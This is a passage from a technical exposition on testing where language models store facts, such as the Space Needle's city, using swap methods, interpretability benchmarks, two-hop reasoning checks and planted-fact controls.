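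$$h' = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-7\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-3\\-4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\-3\end{pmatrix}$$

This measures −3 along the city direction and 1 along the year direction, so the tower is in Paris and still opened in 1962. Swapping neurons can't change the city alone. If we overwrite only the first number, the result is $(3, 1)$, which still means Seattle and 1962 (2.6 and 1.8). If we overwrite only the second, the result is $(2, -6)$, which means Paris and 1889 (−3.6 and 5.2).

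In a real network nobody knows the city direction beforehand, so DAS learns it. The experimenter chooses the number of directions, $k$, and starts with $k$ random ones at right angles to one another. Training then performs many swaps and uses gradient descent to adjust the directions, but not the network's weights, until the network gives the answers the causal model predicts.

Because $P$ is trained, it can overfit. The training landmarks should therefore exclude the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower, and the test should also use new wordings. If a projection trained on other landmarks still turns "Seattle" into "Paris", it must capture a city variable that landmarks share.

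### RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset for testing whether a swap changes the intended attribute and leaves the others unchanged. It covers five types of entity, the largest being 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, language and continent. If researchers swap Tokyo's continent into a prompt about Paris, for example, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. The *Cause* score is how often the answer about the swapped attribute changes to the source's value, and the *Iso* score is how often the answers about other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

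Huang and colleagues tested the version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights, swapping parts of the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name and reporting the best layer. On held-out entities, overwriting the whole activation scored 40.5% and DAS scored 56.5%. A version of DAS that also trains on the Iso demand scored 60.1%, and 65.6% when the entities were familiar but the wordings were new. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a swap that changed nothing would score about 50%. The tests generally kept only questions that the model answers correctly, so such a swap would average an Iso score near 100% with a Cause score near zero.

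Measuring both Cause and Iso also changes where the fact appears to be stored. For the country of a city, the improved version of DAS found directions with a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onwards. But the Iso score was only 0.5 at layer 8 and rose to 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score peaked. An experimenter who checked only whether the country changed could have chosen a layer where the country was still mixed up with other attributes.

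No supervised method could separate certain pairs of attributes, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. This is probably because of how the model represents them, but it may also come from the scoring, which treats the attributes as independent. If a model derives the language from the country, a perfect swap of the country should change the language too, but the Iso score would count that change as a mistake. For the same reason, a test on the Space Needle should list the country among the answers that have to change.

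*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes three of RAVEL's attributes alongside other tasks and gives every method the same pairs of prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. The table gives the IIA at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

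| What the experimenter swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 62% | 53% | 57% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 72% | 57% | 57% |
| A learned selection of neurons | 80% | 59% | 64% |
| Directions found by DAS | 83% | 64% | 70% |
| Directions found by DAS with a non-linear step added | 89% | 79% | 79% |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In half of the tests, the answer should stay the same, so a swap that did nothing would again score at least about 50%. The best method scores well above that for countries, though about a fifth of its swaps still fail. These scores are averages over many cities, so a claim about one landmark needs its own test.

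A low score is hard to interpret. In the benchmark's arithmetic task, the causal model included a variable for carrying the one in sums such as 17 + 25. No method got above 44% in Gemma 2, which is about chance, or above 65% in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may encode it in a way these methods can't find.

### The subspace illusion

A swap can also succeed along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so only the third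 carries the input to the output.

Now swap from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, scaled to length 1. The difference between the two activations is $(4, 0, 4)$, and its projection is $(2, 2, 0)$, so the result is

$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had been 5, even though the third number is still 1. The swap read the difference between the inputs from the first number and wrote it into the second, which activated a normally inactive path.

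In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of each MLP layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the variable that encodes which of the two names came first in the Mary-and-John task. In the MLP layer at layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, a swap along one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the second matrix's output, and overwriting all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. By contrast, a swap along a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, and still did so after a similar removal. They also found an effective direction in the MLP layer after replacing the layer's weights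 with random numbers.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swaps along a single direction in an MLP layer's activations could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they no longer worked once the ignored part of the direction was removed. They also showed that such swaps are closely related to rank-one edits. A swap along $v$ adds a multiple of $v$ to the layer's activations, so the layer's output shifts by a multiple of $Wv$, much as ROME's edit shifts it by a multiple of $\Lambda$. For every such swap, some rank-one edit makes the identical change to the output at that token. Conversely, a slightly more general intervention on one direction closely matched ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35, and its rewrite scores fell below 0.001 without the ignored part. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at almost any layer, since an edit can activate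 an idle path whether or not the layer stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so a correct direction may well include a part that has no effect. In the three-number network, they take the correct direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, and remove the part that doesn't affect the output. A swap along what remains, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

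However, this counterexample depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If the vector is scaled back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments, it gives the full 5. The idle-path direction then also gives 5, because removing the ignored part turns both directions into multiples of $(0, 2, 1)$. The three-number network is too small for this test to distinguish them.

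Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the preference by half still matters. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of landmarks and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to satisfy a causal model that always returns the source prompt's answer, and that model is easy to align with almost any network that gives the answer.

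The disagreement over the word matters little for a storage claim. If a swap can succeed in a layer with random weights, its success doesn't show that the layer learned anything. Makelov and colleagues recommend making the swap in the residual stream instead, because everything the network computes at a token position has to pass through it.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

DAS only rotates activations before swapping them, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function in place of the rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on this function, one can align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A powerful enough function could then detect from the activations that the input mentions the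 Eiffel Tower, retrieve "Paris" from its own parameters, and produce whatever activations make the network output "Paris", so the fact would be stored in the function.

Their experiments confirm that this can happen in practice. On the Mary-and-John task, non-linear functions reached an IIA of 100% in language models with random weights, and also aligned the task with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do it. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the function needed may itself indicate something about what a network has learned.

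The proof doesn't cover linear functions, but relying on them assumes that networks encode information linearly, and some information may be encoded in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. That is a serious problem for a general theory of what networks compute, but less serious for a storage claim, because the experimenter has to fix the units and size budget in advance anyway. They can specify a linear projection with, say, ten directions, and a failure then means that the search found no linear city variable of that size. The objection does bear on the highest scores in the table above. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls to make sure that methods with non-linear steps find variables already in the model rather than learning those variables on their own.

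### Controls for a swap

These objections and replies suggest several controls for the Space Needle.

- Fix the number of directions beforehand and train an equally large projection at every control site.
- Keep both towers and half of the wordings out of training.
- Report the answers that should change separately from those that should not, and compare them with the results of no swap and of a complete swap.
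- Train another projection on scrambled cities and test it on the true ones. This measures how much any trained projection achieves, as in Eftekharizadeh's control with scrambled labels.
- Repeat the search after replacing the site's weights with random numbers.
- If the swap takes place inside an MLP layer, check that it still works without the part that the second matrix ignores.
- Repeat the swap at a checkpoint from before the model learned the fact. With the Space Needle as the source, it should not produce "Seattle" there, even if it works for landmarks that the model already knows.

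### From activations to weights

A swap that passes all these controls shows where the model represents the city, but like other tests on activations, it does not show which weights supply it. The projection is also the same for every landmark, so it identifies a general city variable and nothing specific to the Space Needle.

A *bridging test* would connect the swap to weights. Experimenters would check that the city is absent from the site's input, present in its output, and lost when they remove the candidate weights. MLP layers suit this test because an MLP layer's output depends only on its input at that token position and its own weights.

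Wu and colleagues did something similar for the order of the names in the Mary-and-John task, though without removing weights. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the IIA was about 11% for the stream entering the layer, 48% for the layer's attention output, and 69% for the stream leaving it. Most of the information therefore reached the last token's stream in that layer. But attention copies information from other positions, so the rise doesn't mean that the layer's weights contained it.

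For a stored fact, the hardest part is showing that the city is absent from the input. The input has to identify the tower, or the layer could not look anything up, and a trained projection can turn this identity into a city by borrowing the association from the weights under test. The two-landmark matrix with right-angled keys shows how. The model answers "Seattle" if the first number of the output is larger than the second, and the difference between them is

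$$(2.6 - 3.0)\,k_1 + (1.8 + 1.0)\,k_2 = -0.4\,k_1 + 2.8\,k_2$$

for a key $(k_1, k_2)$. This equals 2 for the Space Needle's key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, and −2 for the Colosseum's, $(0.8, -0.6)$. A swap along $(-0.4, 2.8)$ thus exchanges Seattle and Rome perfectly, and the city seems to be present in the keys already. But the keys are arbitrary labels, and the direction comes entirely from the matrix. DAS could easily find it, because it trains the projection by following gradients back through that matrix.

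Removing the candidate weights before testing the input fixes this. The projection then can't rely on those weights for the Space Needle, but a city that is in the input can still reach later layers through the residual stream. For the rank-one part of layer 12, the test has five steps, all at the last token of the landmark's name.

1. Using other landmarks, learn a projection for the city just after the MLP layer, and check it on held-out landmarks.
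2. Copy the Space Needle's city from there into a run on the Eiffel Tower. The model should answer "Seattle", and the year should remain 1889.
3. Remove the candidate part from the matrix. Learn a second projection just before the MLP layer, again from other landmarks, and copy the Space Needle's city from there. The model should still answer "Paris".
4. With the part still missing, run the Space Needle prompt again and copy its city from just after the MLP layer into an Eiffel Tower run on the intact model. The answer should again be "Paris". With Pike Place Market as the source, it should be "Seattle".
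5. Repeat the third and fourth steps after removing control parts instead. The Space Needle's city should still be present after the layer.

The experimenter should record the log-probability of "Seattle" as well as the top answer, because a weak signal in the input would suggest that the site amplifies that signal.

| City before the MLP layer | City after it | City after it, without the candidate part | Most likely explanation |
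|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | Absent | The candidate part supplies the city |
| Absent | Present | Present | Other weights in the layer supply it |
| Present | Present | Present | The layer relays what earlier layers supplied |
| Weak | Strong | Weak | The candidate part amplifies the city |

The test includes Pike Place Market to detect whether earlier layers have learned to give the Space Needle the same key as other Seattle landmarks. If they have, the candidate part would appear to be the source of the Space Needle's city, but removing it would also stop the model from giving the correct city for Pike Place Market.

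The test can also miss a true site. If a later layer has its own copy of the Eiffel Tower's location, that layer may add "Paris" back after the swap in the second step and hide the effect. A failure at that step is therefore evidence against the claim only if a search for copies has found none.

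## Checking that the model reasons with the stored association

A site that passes the bridging test supplies the city when someone asks where the Space Needle is. But if the model has stored that fact, it should also be able to reason with it, for instance to name the state the Space Needle is in. If the model can only produce "Seattle" after certain words, the site may hold memorized text instead of a fact about the Space Needle.

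### Memorized text that a model cannot use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give the clearest demonstration in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half, whose biographies the models had also been trained on.

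When a model read a biography, it predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy, but it averaged only 9.7% on questions about the held-out people. It got 33% of birth dates right and almost none of the other details. Using larger models, training for up to 1,350 passes through the data, and trying many fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem.

From the activations just after the person's name, a nearly linear probe could identify the employer only about 1% of the time, and it did little better until the word just before the employer. The model failed because it had learned to predict the employer from everything before it in the biography. In key–value terms, the key was a combination of birthday, city, university and major, and a question that contains only the name does not produce that key. Dates of birth did better because they came straight after the name.

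More varied training text solved the problem. Training on five differently worded biographies per person raised accuracy to 41%. Using the same six sentences in five different orders raised it to 70%, and combining both kinds of variation raised it to 96.6%. The probe could then read all six details almost perfectly immediately after the name. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved results for the others. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result for larger models, which could act on descriptions of invented chatbots only after training on paraphrases of them.

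If a model had read about the Space Needle in only one guidebook paragraph, a site could pass every removal and grafting test on that paragraph while storing only which word comes next in it. This is unlikely for a famous tower, which people describe in many different ways, but it is a real risk for rare facts and for invented towers that an experimenter adds to the training data.

### Predicting what a new value should change

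If the site holds a key–value pair, we should be able to predict the effects of changing the value. Suppose we replace the Space Needle's part of the matrix, $v_{\text{Seattle}}\,k^\top$, with $v_{\text{Portland}}\,k^\top$. We take the new value from a landmark in Portland, Oregon, whose key–value pair we have found in the same layer. ROME would instead search for a vector that makes the model output "Portland", but that vector might make the word more likely without representing the city.

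| Question | Answer before | Predicted answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is the Space Needle in? | Seattle | Portland |
| Which state contains the Space Needle's city? | Washington | Oregon |
| Is the Space Needle north of Tacoma? | Yes | No |
| Are the Space Needle and Pike Place Market in the same city? | Yes | No |
| Which tower is the symbol of Seattle? | Space Needle | Space Needle |
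| When did the Space Needle open? | 1962 | 1962 |

The second question is a two-hop question, because it needs one fact about the tower and another about the city. The fifth is a reversed question. Its answer should stay the same because it names Seattle and not the tower, so the layer never receives the Space Needle's key. Researchers call this one-way learning the reversal curse, and it also affected the film pairs. A reversed question that lists the candidates, such as "Which of these is in Portland, the Space Needle or the Willis Tower?", does name the tower, so the new value should affect the answer.

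Each comparison has only two possible answers, so a model can easily get one right by guessing. An experimenter therefore needs many comparisons, with "yes" and "no" equally common among the predicted answers. If a model guessed on twenty unrelated comparisons, it would match at least fifteen of the predicted answers only about 2% of the time.

A full set of correct predictions would show that later layers treat what the site writes as a city, which rules out a site that merely makes one word more likely. It would not show where the fact was originally stored. In the two-matrix counterexample, editing the empty matrix changed the total that later layers receive, so it would also have changed the answer about the state. The test has to be combined with removal and grafting to provide evidence about where the fact is stored.

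### Pairs that never occur together

A model can also place the Space Needle in Washington State without using its stored association between the tower and Seattle. Many pages mention both the tower and the state, and training on them may have created a direct association between the two.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of 7,232 two-hop questions that avoid this problem. A typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document. They also repeated each question without the subject ("in the year the person was born") and dropped it for any model that still got it right, since that model might have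 guessed. They counted only questions for which the model knew both facts separately, and they did not let it write out intermediate steps.

Without written reasoning, GPT-4o answered 7.6% of these questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 8.4%. GPT-4o reached 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. Success without written reasoning depended heavily on the type of intermediate answer. The two models got 84.5% and 82.6% right when it was a country, but 5.7% and 6.7% when it was a year. A comparable set of questions without the precautions against shortcuts gave scores about three times as high on average. In an older dataset of two-hop questions about celebrities, the subject and answer of 85% of the questions appeared together in one open training corpus.

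These models date from 2024, and the percentages for newer ones may be quite different. The precautions still matter for the Space Needle. It is a poor subject for such a test because so much text mentions it together with well-known facts about Seattle and Washington. The second fact would have to be obscure, such as the official state fossil (the Columbian mammoth), and the experimenter would have to search the training data to confirm that no document mentions both the fossil and the Space Needle, so it would be easier to use an invented tower.

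Changing the value at the site provides another way to detect a shortcut, because a direct association with Washington would not change along with the city. Let $D$ be the log-probability of "Washington" minus that of "Oregon". Suppose that the route through the city contributes $r$ in favour of whichever state the city is in, and that the shortcut always contributes $s$ in favour of Washington. Then

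$$D_{\text{before}} = r + s, \qquad D_{\text{after}} = -r + s$$

If $D$ falls from 3 to −1, then $r = 2$ and $s = 1$. The model now answers "Oregon", although a third of its original preference for Washington came from something other than the site. This calculation assumes that the contributions are additive and that the model links both cities to their states equally strongly. A second copy of the fact that still supplies "Seattle" would also increase $s$.

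### Swapping Texas for California

Several groups have tried to observe the intermediate step directly. The best-known example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers trained a more interpretable replacement for the model's MLP neurons, made of 30 million features that are each active on few inputs. They traced which features influenced which on this prompt and grouped those with related meanings. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

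The researchers then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it name something that was not a capital. In the most informative test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had identified the "California" features on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

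A model that relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not have responded this way. But the researchers also found evidence that this shortcut operates alongside the two-step route, and a swap strong enough to change the answer doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. Some swaps to places other than US states needed stronger interventions. The researchers chose the example because their method had worked on it, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

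In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar structure in the ordinary MLP neurons of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their automatic search selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. For five of the six groups, multiplying the group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model give capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron linked to capitals could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

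This is only a partial replication, because Arora and colleagues amplified or suppressed neurons but did not replace Texas with another state. For the Dallas example, they also chose a separate factor for each group of neurons from a range of −4 to 4. Both studies give good evidence that these models can use a state as an intermediate step, but because they changed activations, they do not identify the weights that link Dallas to Texas.

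### Which copy serves which hop

A new fact can be either the first or the second step in a chain of reasoning, and the two roles seem to depend on different layers. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt fine-tuned OLMo-7B on invented facts and tested whether it could combine them with facts it already knew. In the dataset where the new fact came first, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then had to name the language spoken in his city. In the dataset where it came second, the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

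Feng and colleagues divide the components that make this possible into three kinds. *Informative* components store the new fact as a change in their weights. *Upstream* components turn the prompt into the right input for them, and *downstream* components turn their output into the answer. To find the informative ones, Feng and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much grafting each component's fine-tuned weights into the original model would help the model give the right answer. They call this estimate the component's informative score.

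The most informative components were early and middle MLP layers at the person's name when the new fact was the first step, and late MLP layers at the end of the prompt when it was the second. Some late attention heads also stored part of the information. Feng and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with some of the 32 layers frozen. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the candidates, where 0 is best.

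| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | New fact as first step: direct question | New fact as first step: two-hop question | New fact as second step: direct question | New fact as second step: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

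The model answered direct questions perfectly whether it had to store the facts in early or late layers, but two-hop questions revealed a difference. A fact stored in the last eight layers was of little use as the first step, presumably because too few layers remained to look up the second fact. A fact stored only in the first 24 layers was of little use as the second step, because those layers ran before the model had identified which city to look up.

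This complicates the claim that layer 12 stores the Space Needle's location. "Which state contains the Space Needle's city?" uses the location as the first step, so a copy in an early or middle layer could answer it. "Which city is the tower that John Graham helped to design in?" uses the same fact as the second step and may depend on a later copy. Removing the part of layer 12 could therefore make the model fail the first question but still answer the second. Nief and colleagues found two routes, one at the subject's name and one at the end of the prompt, which are consistent with this explanation, although their experiments covered only single-hop questions.

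Feng and colleagues studied facts the model learned in fine-tuning, and the two-hop results appeared only at certain learning rates. Freezing layers also shows where a fact *can* be stored, which may not be where ordinary training would store it. The informative scores are better evidence of where it would, because the researchers calculated them after fine-tuning with no layers frozen.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar limitation in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The model learned every separate fact and also trained on two-hop questions built from some of them. It could then answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training. Longer training did not remove this limitation.

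By layer 5 the model usually had a good representation of the intermediate answer, so the first step had worked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers had learned to turn finished answers into output rather than to reason from an intermediate one. Training the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors rather than text, greatly improved the results. Running the same four layers twice also worked, which made what they had learned available for both steps.

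Both remedies also fit the simpler explanation that the upper layers had no copy of the second fact. Training the upper layers on the missing facts gives them a copy, and running the layers twice lets one copy serve both steps. Under either explanation, a model can hold both facts and still be unable to combine them.

### What edits do to implied facts

If a model reasons with an edited fact, the edit should also change the model's answers about whatever follows from that fact. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. Two benchmarks from 2023 test for them, MQuAKE with multi-hop questions and RippleEdits with several kinds of implied fact. On both, edits that changed the direct answer often left the answers that depend on it unchanged.

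Newer editing methods have the same difficulty. *SUIT* (2025) compares a new method with MEMIT and the more recent AlphaEdit on 100 edits to facts about popular subjects. In the examples below, mostly from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), an edit has given the musician Prince a different sibling.

| What the question tests | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.131 |
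| Edited fact as first step | Profession of Prince's sibling | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.256 |
| Edited fact as second step | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical consequence | The new sibling's own sibling | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.188 |
| Other facts that should stay the same | Mother of Prince | 0.597 | 0.500 | 0.220 |

MEMIT often failed even when the question just used another name for the subject, so its other low scores are weak evidence about reasoning. The two newer methods always handled the other name, so their scores are more informative. They got nearly half of the questions right when the edited fact was the first step, but none when it was the second.

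The results of Feng and colleagues would predict this pattern, because methods of this kind normally edit early or middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name. The question about Paisley Park Records does not name Prince, so the edited layers may never receive the key that triggers the change. However, all three methods may also have scored exactly zero because the model could not answer such questions before the edit.

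High scores can also mislead, because a model can get some of these questions right by copying the edited fact, as *PropMEND* (2025) warns. If the question asks for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, the answer is the new name, so an edit that made the model more likely to produce that name in any context would pass. Asking for the profession of Prince's new sibling is a better test because the edited fact does not contain the answer.

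Some newer methods change the related facts deliberately. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) presents a method that plans changes to a group of related facts together, and reports that it changes more of the implied facts and fewer unrelated ones. That may produce a more useful model, but it weakens the test as evidence about storage. If the edit itself changes the Space Needle's state to Oregon, the answer "Oregon" does not show that the model derived the state from the city.

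### Why an implied answer may stay the same

Suppose we change the value at the site and the model now places the Space Needle in Portland, but still in Washington State. This result alone doesn't rule out that the site holds the fact.

The model may have no route from one fact to the other, since models have to learn such routes. Feng and colleagues taught a model an artificial rule under which a person's city determined an animal. When the model learned the facts about people before the corresponding animals, it could later derive the animals of new people. It mostly could not do so when it learned the animals first, even though it had memorized everything in both cases.

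The researchers then took the weight changes from the stage when the model learned the animals and added them to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the weight changes came from a model that had memorized the animals without first learning the cities, the rank improved only to 8.38. The effects of learning order and of transferring weight changes also appeared in models from three other families. The weights that let a model reason from a fact can therefore be at least partly separate from the weights that store it.

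Models small enough for most localization research often fail to combine facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on two invented facts separately could not combine them without writing out their reasoning. They sometimes could if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began, tested eight-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. Given three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, no model reliably beat guessing. The facts were in the prompt, so a failure to store them could not explain the result.

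The experimenter should therefore first check that the unedited model can answer two-hop questions about other landmarks without shortcuts. A model that can't would fail the test wherever the Space Needle fact is stored, so its failure wouldn't be evidence about layer 12. If the model passes this check, a few more experiments can help distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Why the model still answers "Washington" | Experiment that would support this explanation |
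|---|---|
| Wrong site: the change promotes the word "Portland" but later layers do not treat it as a city | Copying the city part of a real Portland landmark's activation gives "Oregon" |
| Second copy: other weights still supply "Seattle" to the two-hop question | Changing the value in both places gives "Oregon", while changing only the second leaves the direct answer at "Seattle" |
| Shortcut: the model links the tower directly to the state | Copying the city part does not help, but the model does follow the new city when the second fact never appears with the tower |
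| Missing route: the model cannot get from this city to its state internally | Copying the city part does not help, and the model also fails for other landmarks in Portland and Seattle once shortcuts are excluded |

The first two experiments can give similar results, since copying a city into the residual stream may override a second stored copy. Searching for other copies before changing the value helps, as does repeating the change at control sites. If changes at many unrelated sites also turn "Washington" into "Oregon", success at layer 12 is weak evidence, no stronger than an ordinary edit.

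### Active and inert facts

A model may also be better at building on some of the facts it knows than on others. In October 2026, Mehri and Schütze's *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* introduced a distinction between *active* facts, which help a model learn something new, and *inert* facts, which it can recall but cannot build on in a given task.

In one test, researchers start with a relation the model has already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They assign each continent a random animal, for example a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tune the model on sentences saying that, in an invented novel, the emblem of Paris shows a crab, and so on for other places. The sentences never mention continents. If the model then predicts a crab for Munich too, it must have used information it had already stored about Munich and Paris.

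Mehri and Schütze tried this with 70 relations on 11 models of between 2 and 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they measured how often each model could recall the original answers, and how well a linear probe could read those answers from the activations at the end of the subject's name. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on new subjects at 0.87 to 0.92, while recall correlated at only 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's correlation stayed at 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appeared in a large text corpus.

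The probe also helped predict mistakes. If a model wrongly answered "zebra" for Munich, Mehri and Schütze translated the animal back into "Asia" and checked whether the probe had ranked Asia highly for Munich. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of all errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's errors among subjects. The original model's top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

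These are correlations, mostly between whole relations, so they do not prove that making a fact easier to read would make it more useful. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment comes closer to a causal test. When they varied the training text, the details became both readable at the person's name and available for answering questions, but the variation could have caused the two improvements separately. The model may also store a fact well without reasoning with it. If a linear probe cannot read the Space Needle's city at the end of its name, poor performance on further reasoning is weaker evidence against the site.

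The same design could test the proposed site in layer 12. Researchers would assign an animal to each city, fine-tune the model on the animals for many landmarks but not the Space Needle, and check that it gives the tower Seattle's animal. They would then remove the proposed part of layer 12. If the model was using the city supplied by that part, it should no longer give the right animal for the Space Needle, but it should still do so for other Seattle landmarks left out of fine-tuning. Because the assignments are random and new, the model could not have learned the tower's animal directly from pretraining documents.

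## Trying the tests on facts planted in known weights

If a test locates the Space Needle fact in layer 12, nobody can check the result, because nobody knows where the fact really is. Boglioni and colleagues point out that agreement between two methods is not enough, since both may be wrong. Localization tests lack a positive control, meaning a model in which experimenters have put a fact into weights they chose. To be trusted, a method should find that fact and find nothing where nobody put anything. Attribution methods already have a similar check, because Yu and colleagues tested them on invented facts with known source documents.

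### Hiding a sentence and looking for it

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors at random from all the MLP layers and trained only those vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. Each localization method then selected a fixed share of the neurons in every layer. Its score was the share of the planted neurons, those whose vectors had been trained, that it selected.

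They compared five methods:

- *Activations* ranks neurons by how active they are, multiplied by the length of their value vectors.
- *Zero-out* switches off one neuron at a time and measures the damage.
- *Integrated gradients* adds up gradients as the activations rise from zero to their normal values.
- *Slimming* trains a mask over all the neurons at once, to keep the sentence intact with as few of them as possible.
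- *Hard Concrete* does the same but pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

A second benchmark used passages that models had memorized in ordinary pretraining, such as famous quotations and the digits of pi. Nobody knows where models store these passages, so the researchers switched off the neurons that each method selected for a passage and counted how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. Each method selected as many neurons as the researchers had planted in the first two columns, and 0.5% of the neurons in nearly every layer in the last two.

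| Method | Found, 0.1% planted | Found, 1% planted | Accuracy lost on target passage | Accuracy lost on other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 29.7% | 57.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 19.3% | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Zero-out | 14.3% | 4.1% | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 4.3% | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activations | 7.5% | 2.1% | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

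Every method beat chance by a wide margin when facts were planted in 0.1% of the weights, and the two that train a mask did best. Chang and colleagues think this is because training a mask evaluates many neurons together, while the other methods score each one separately.

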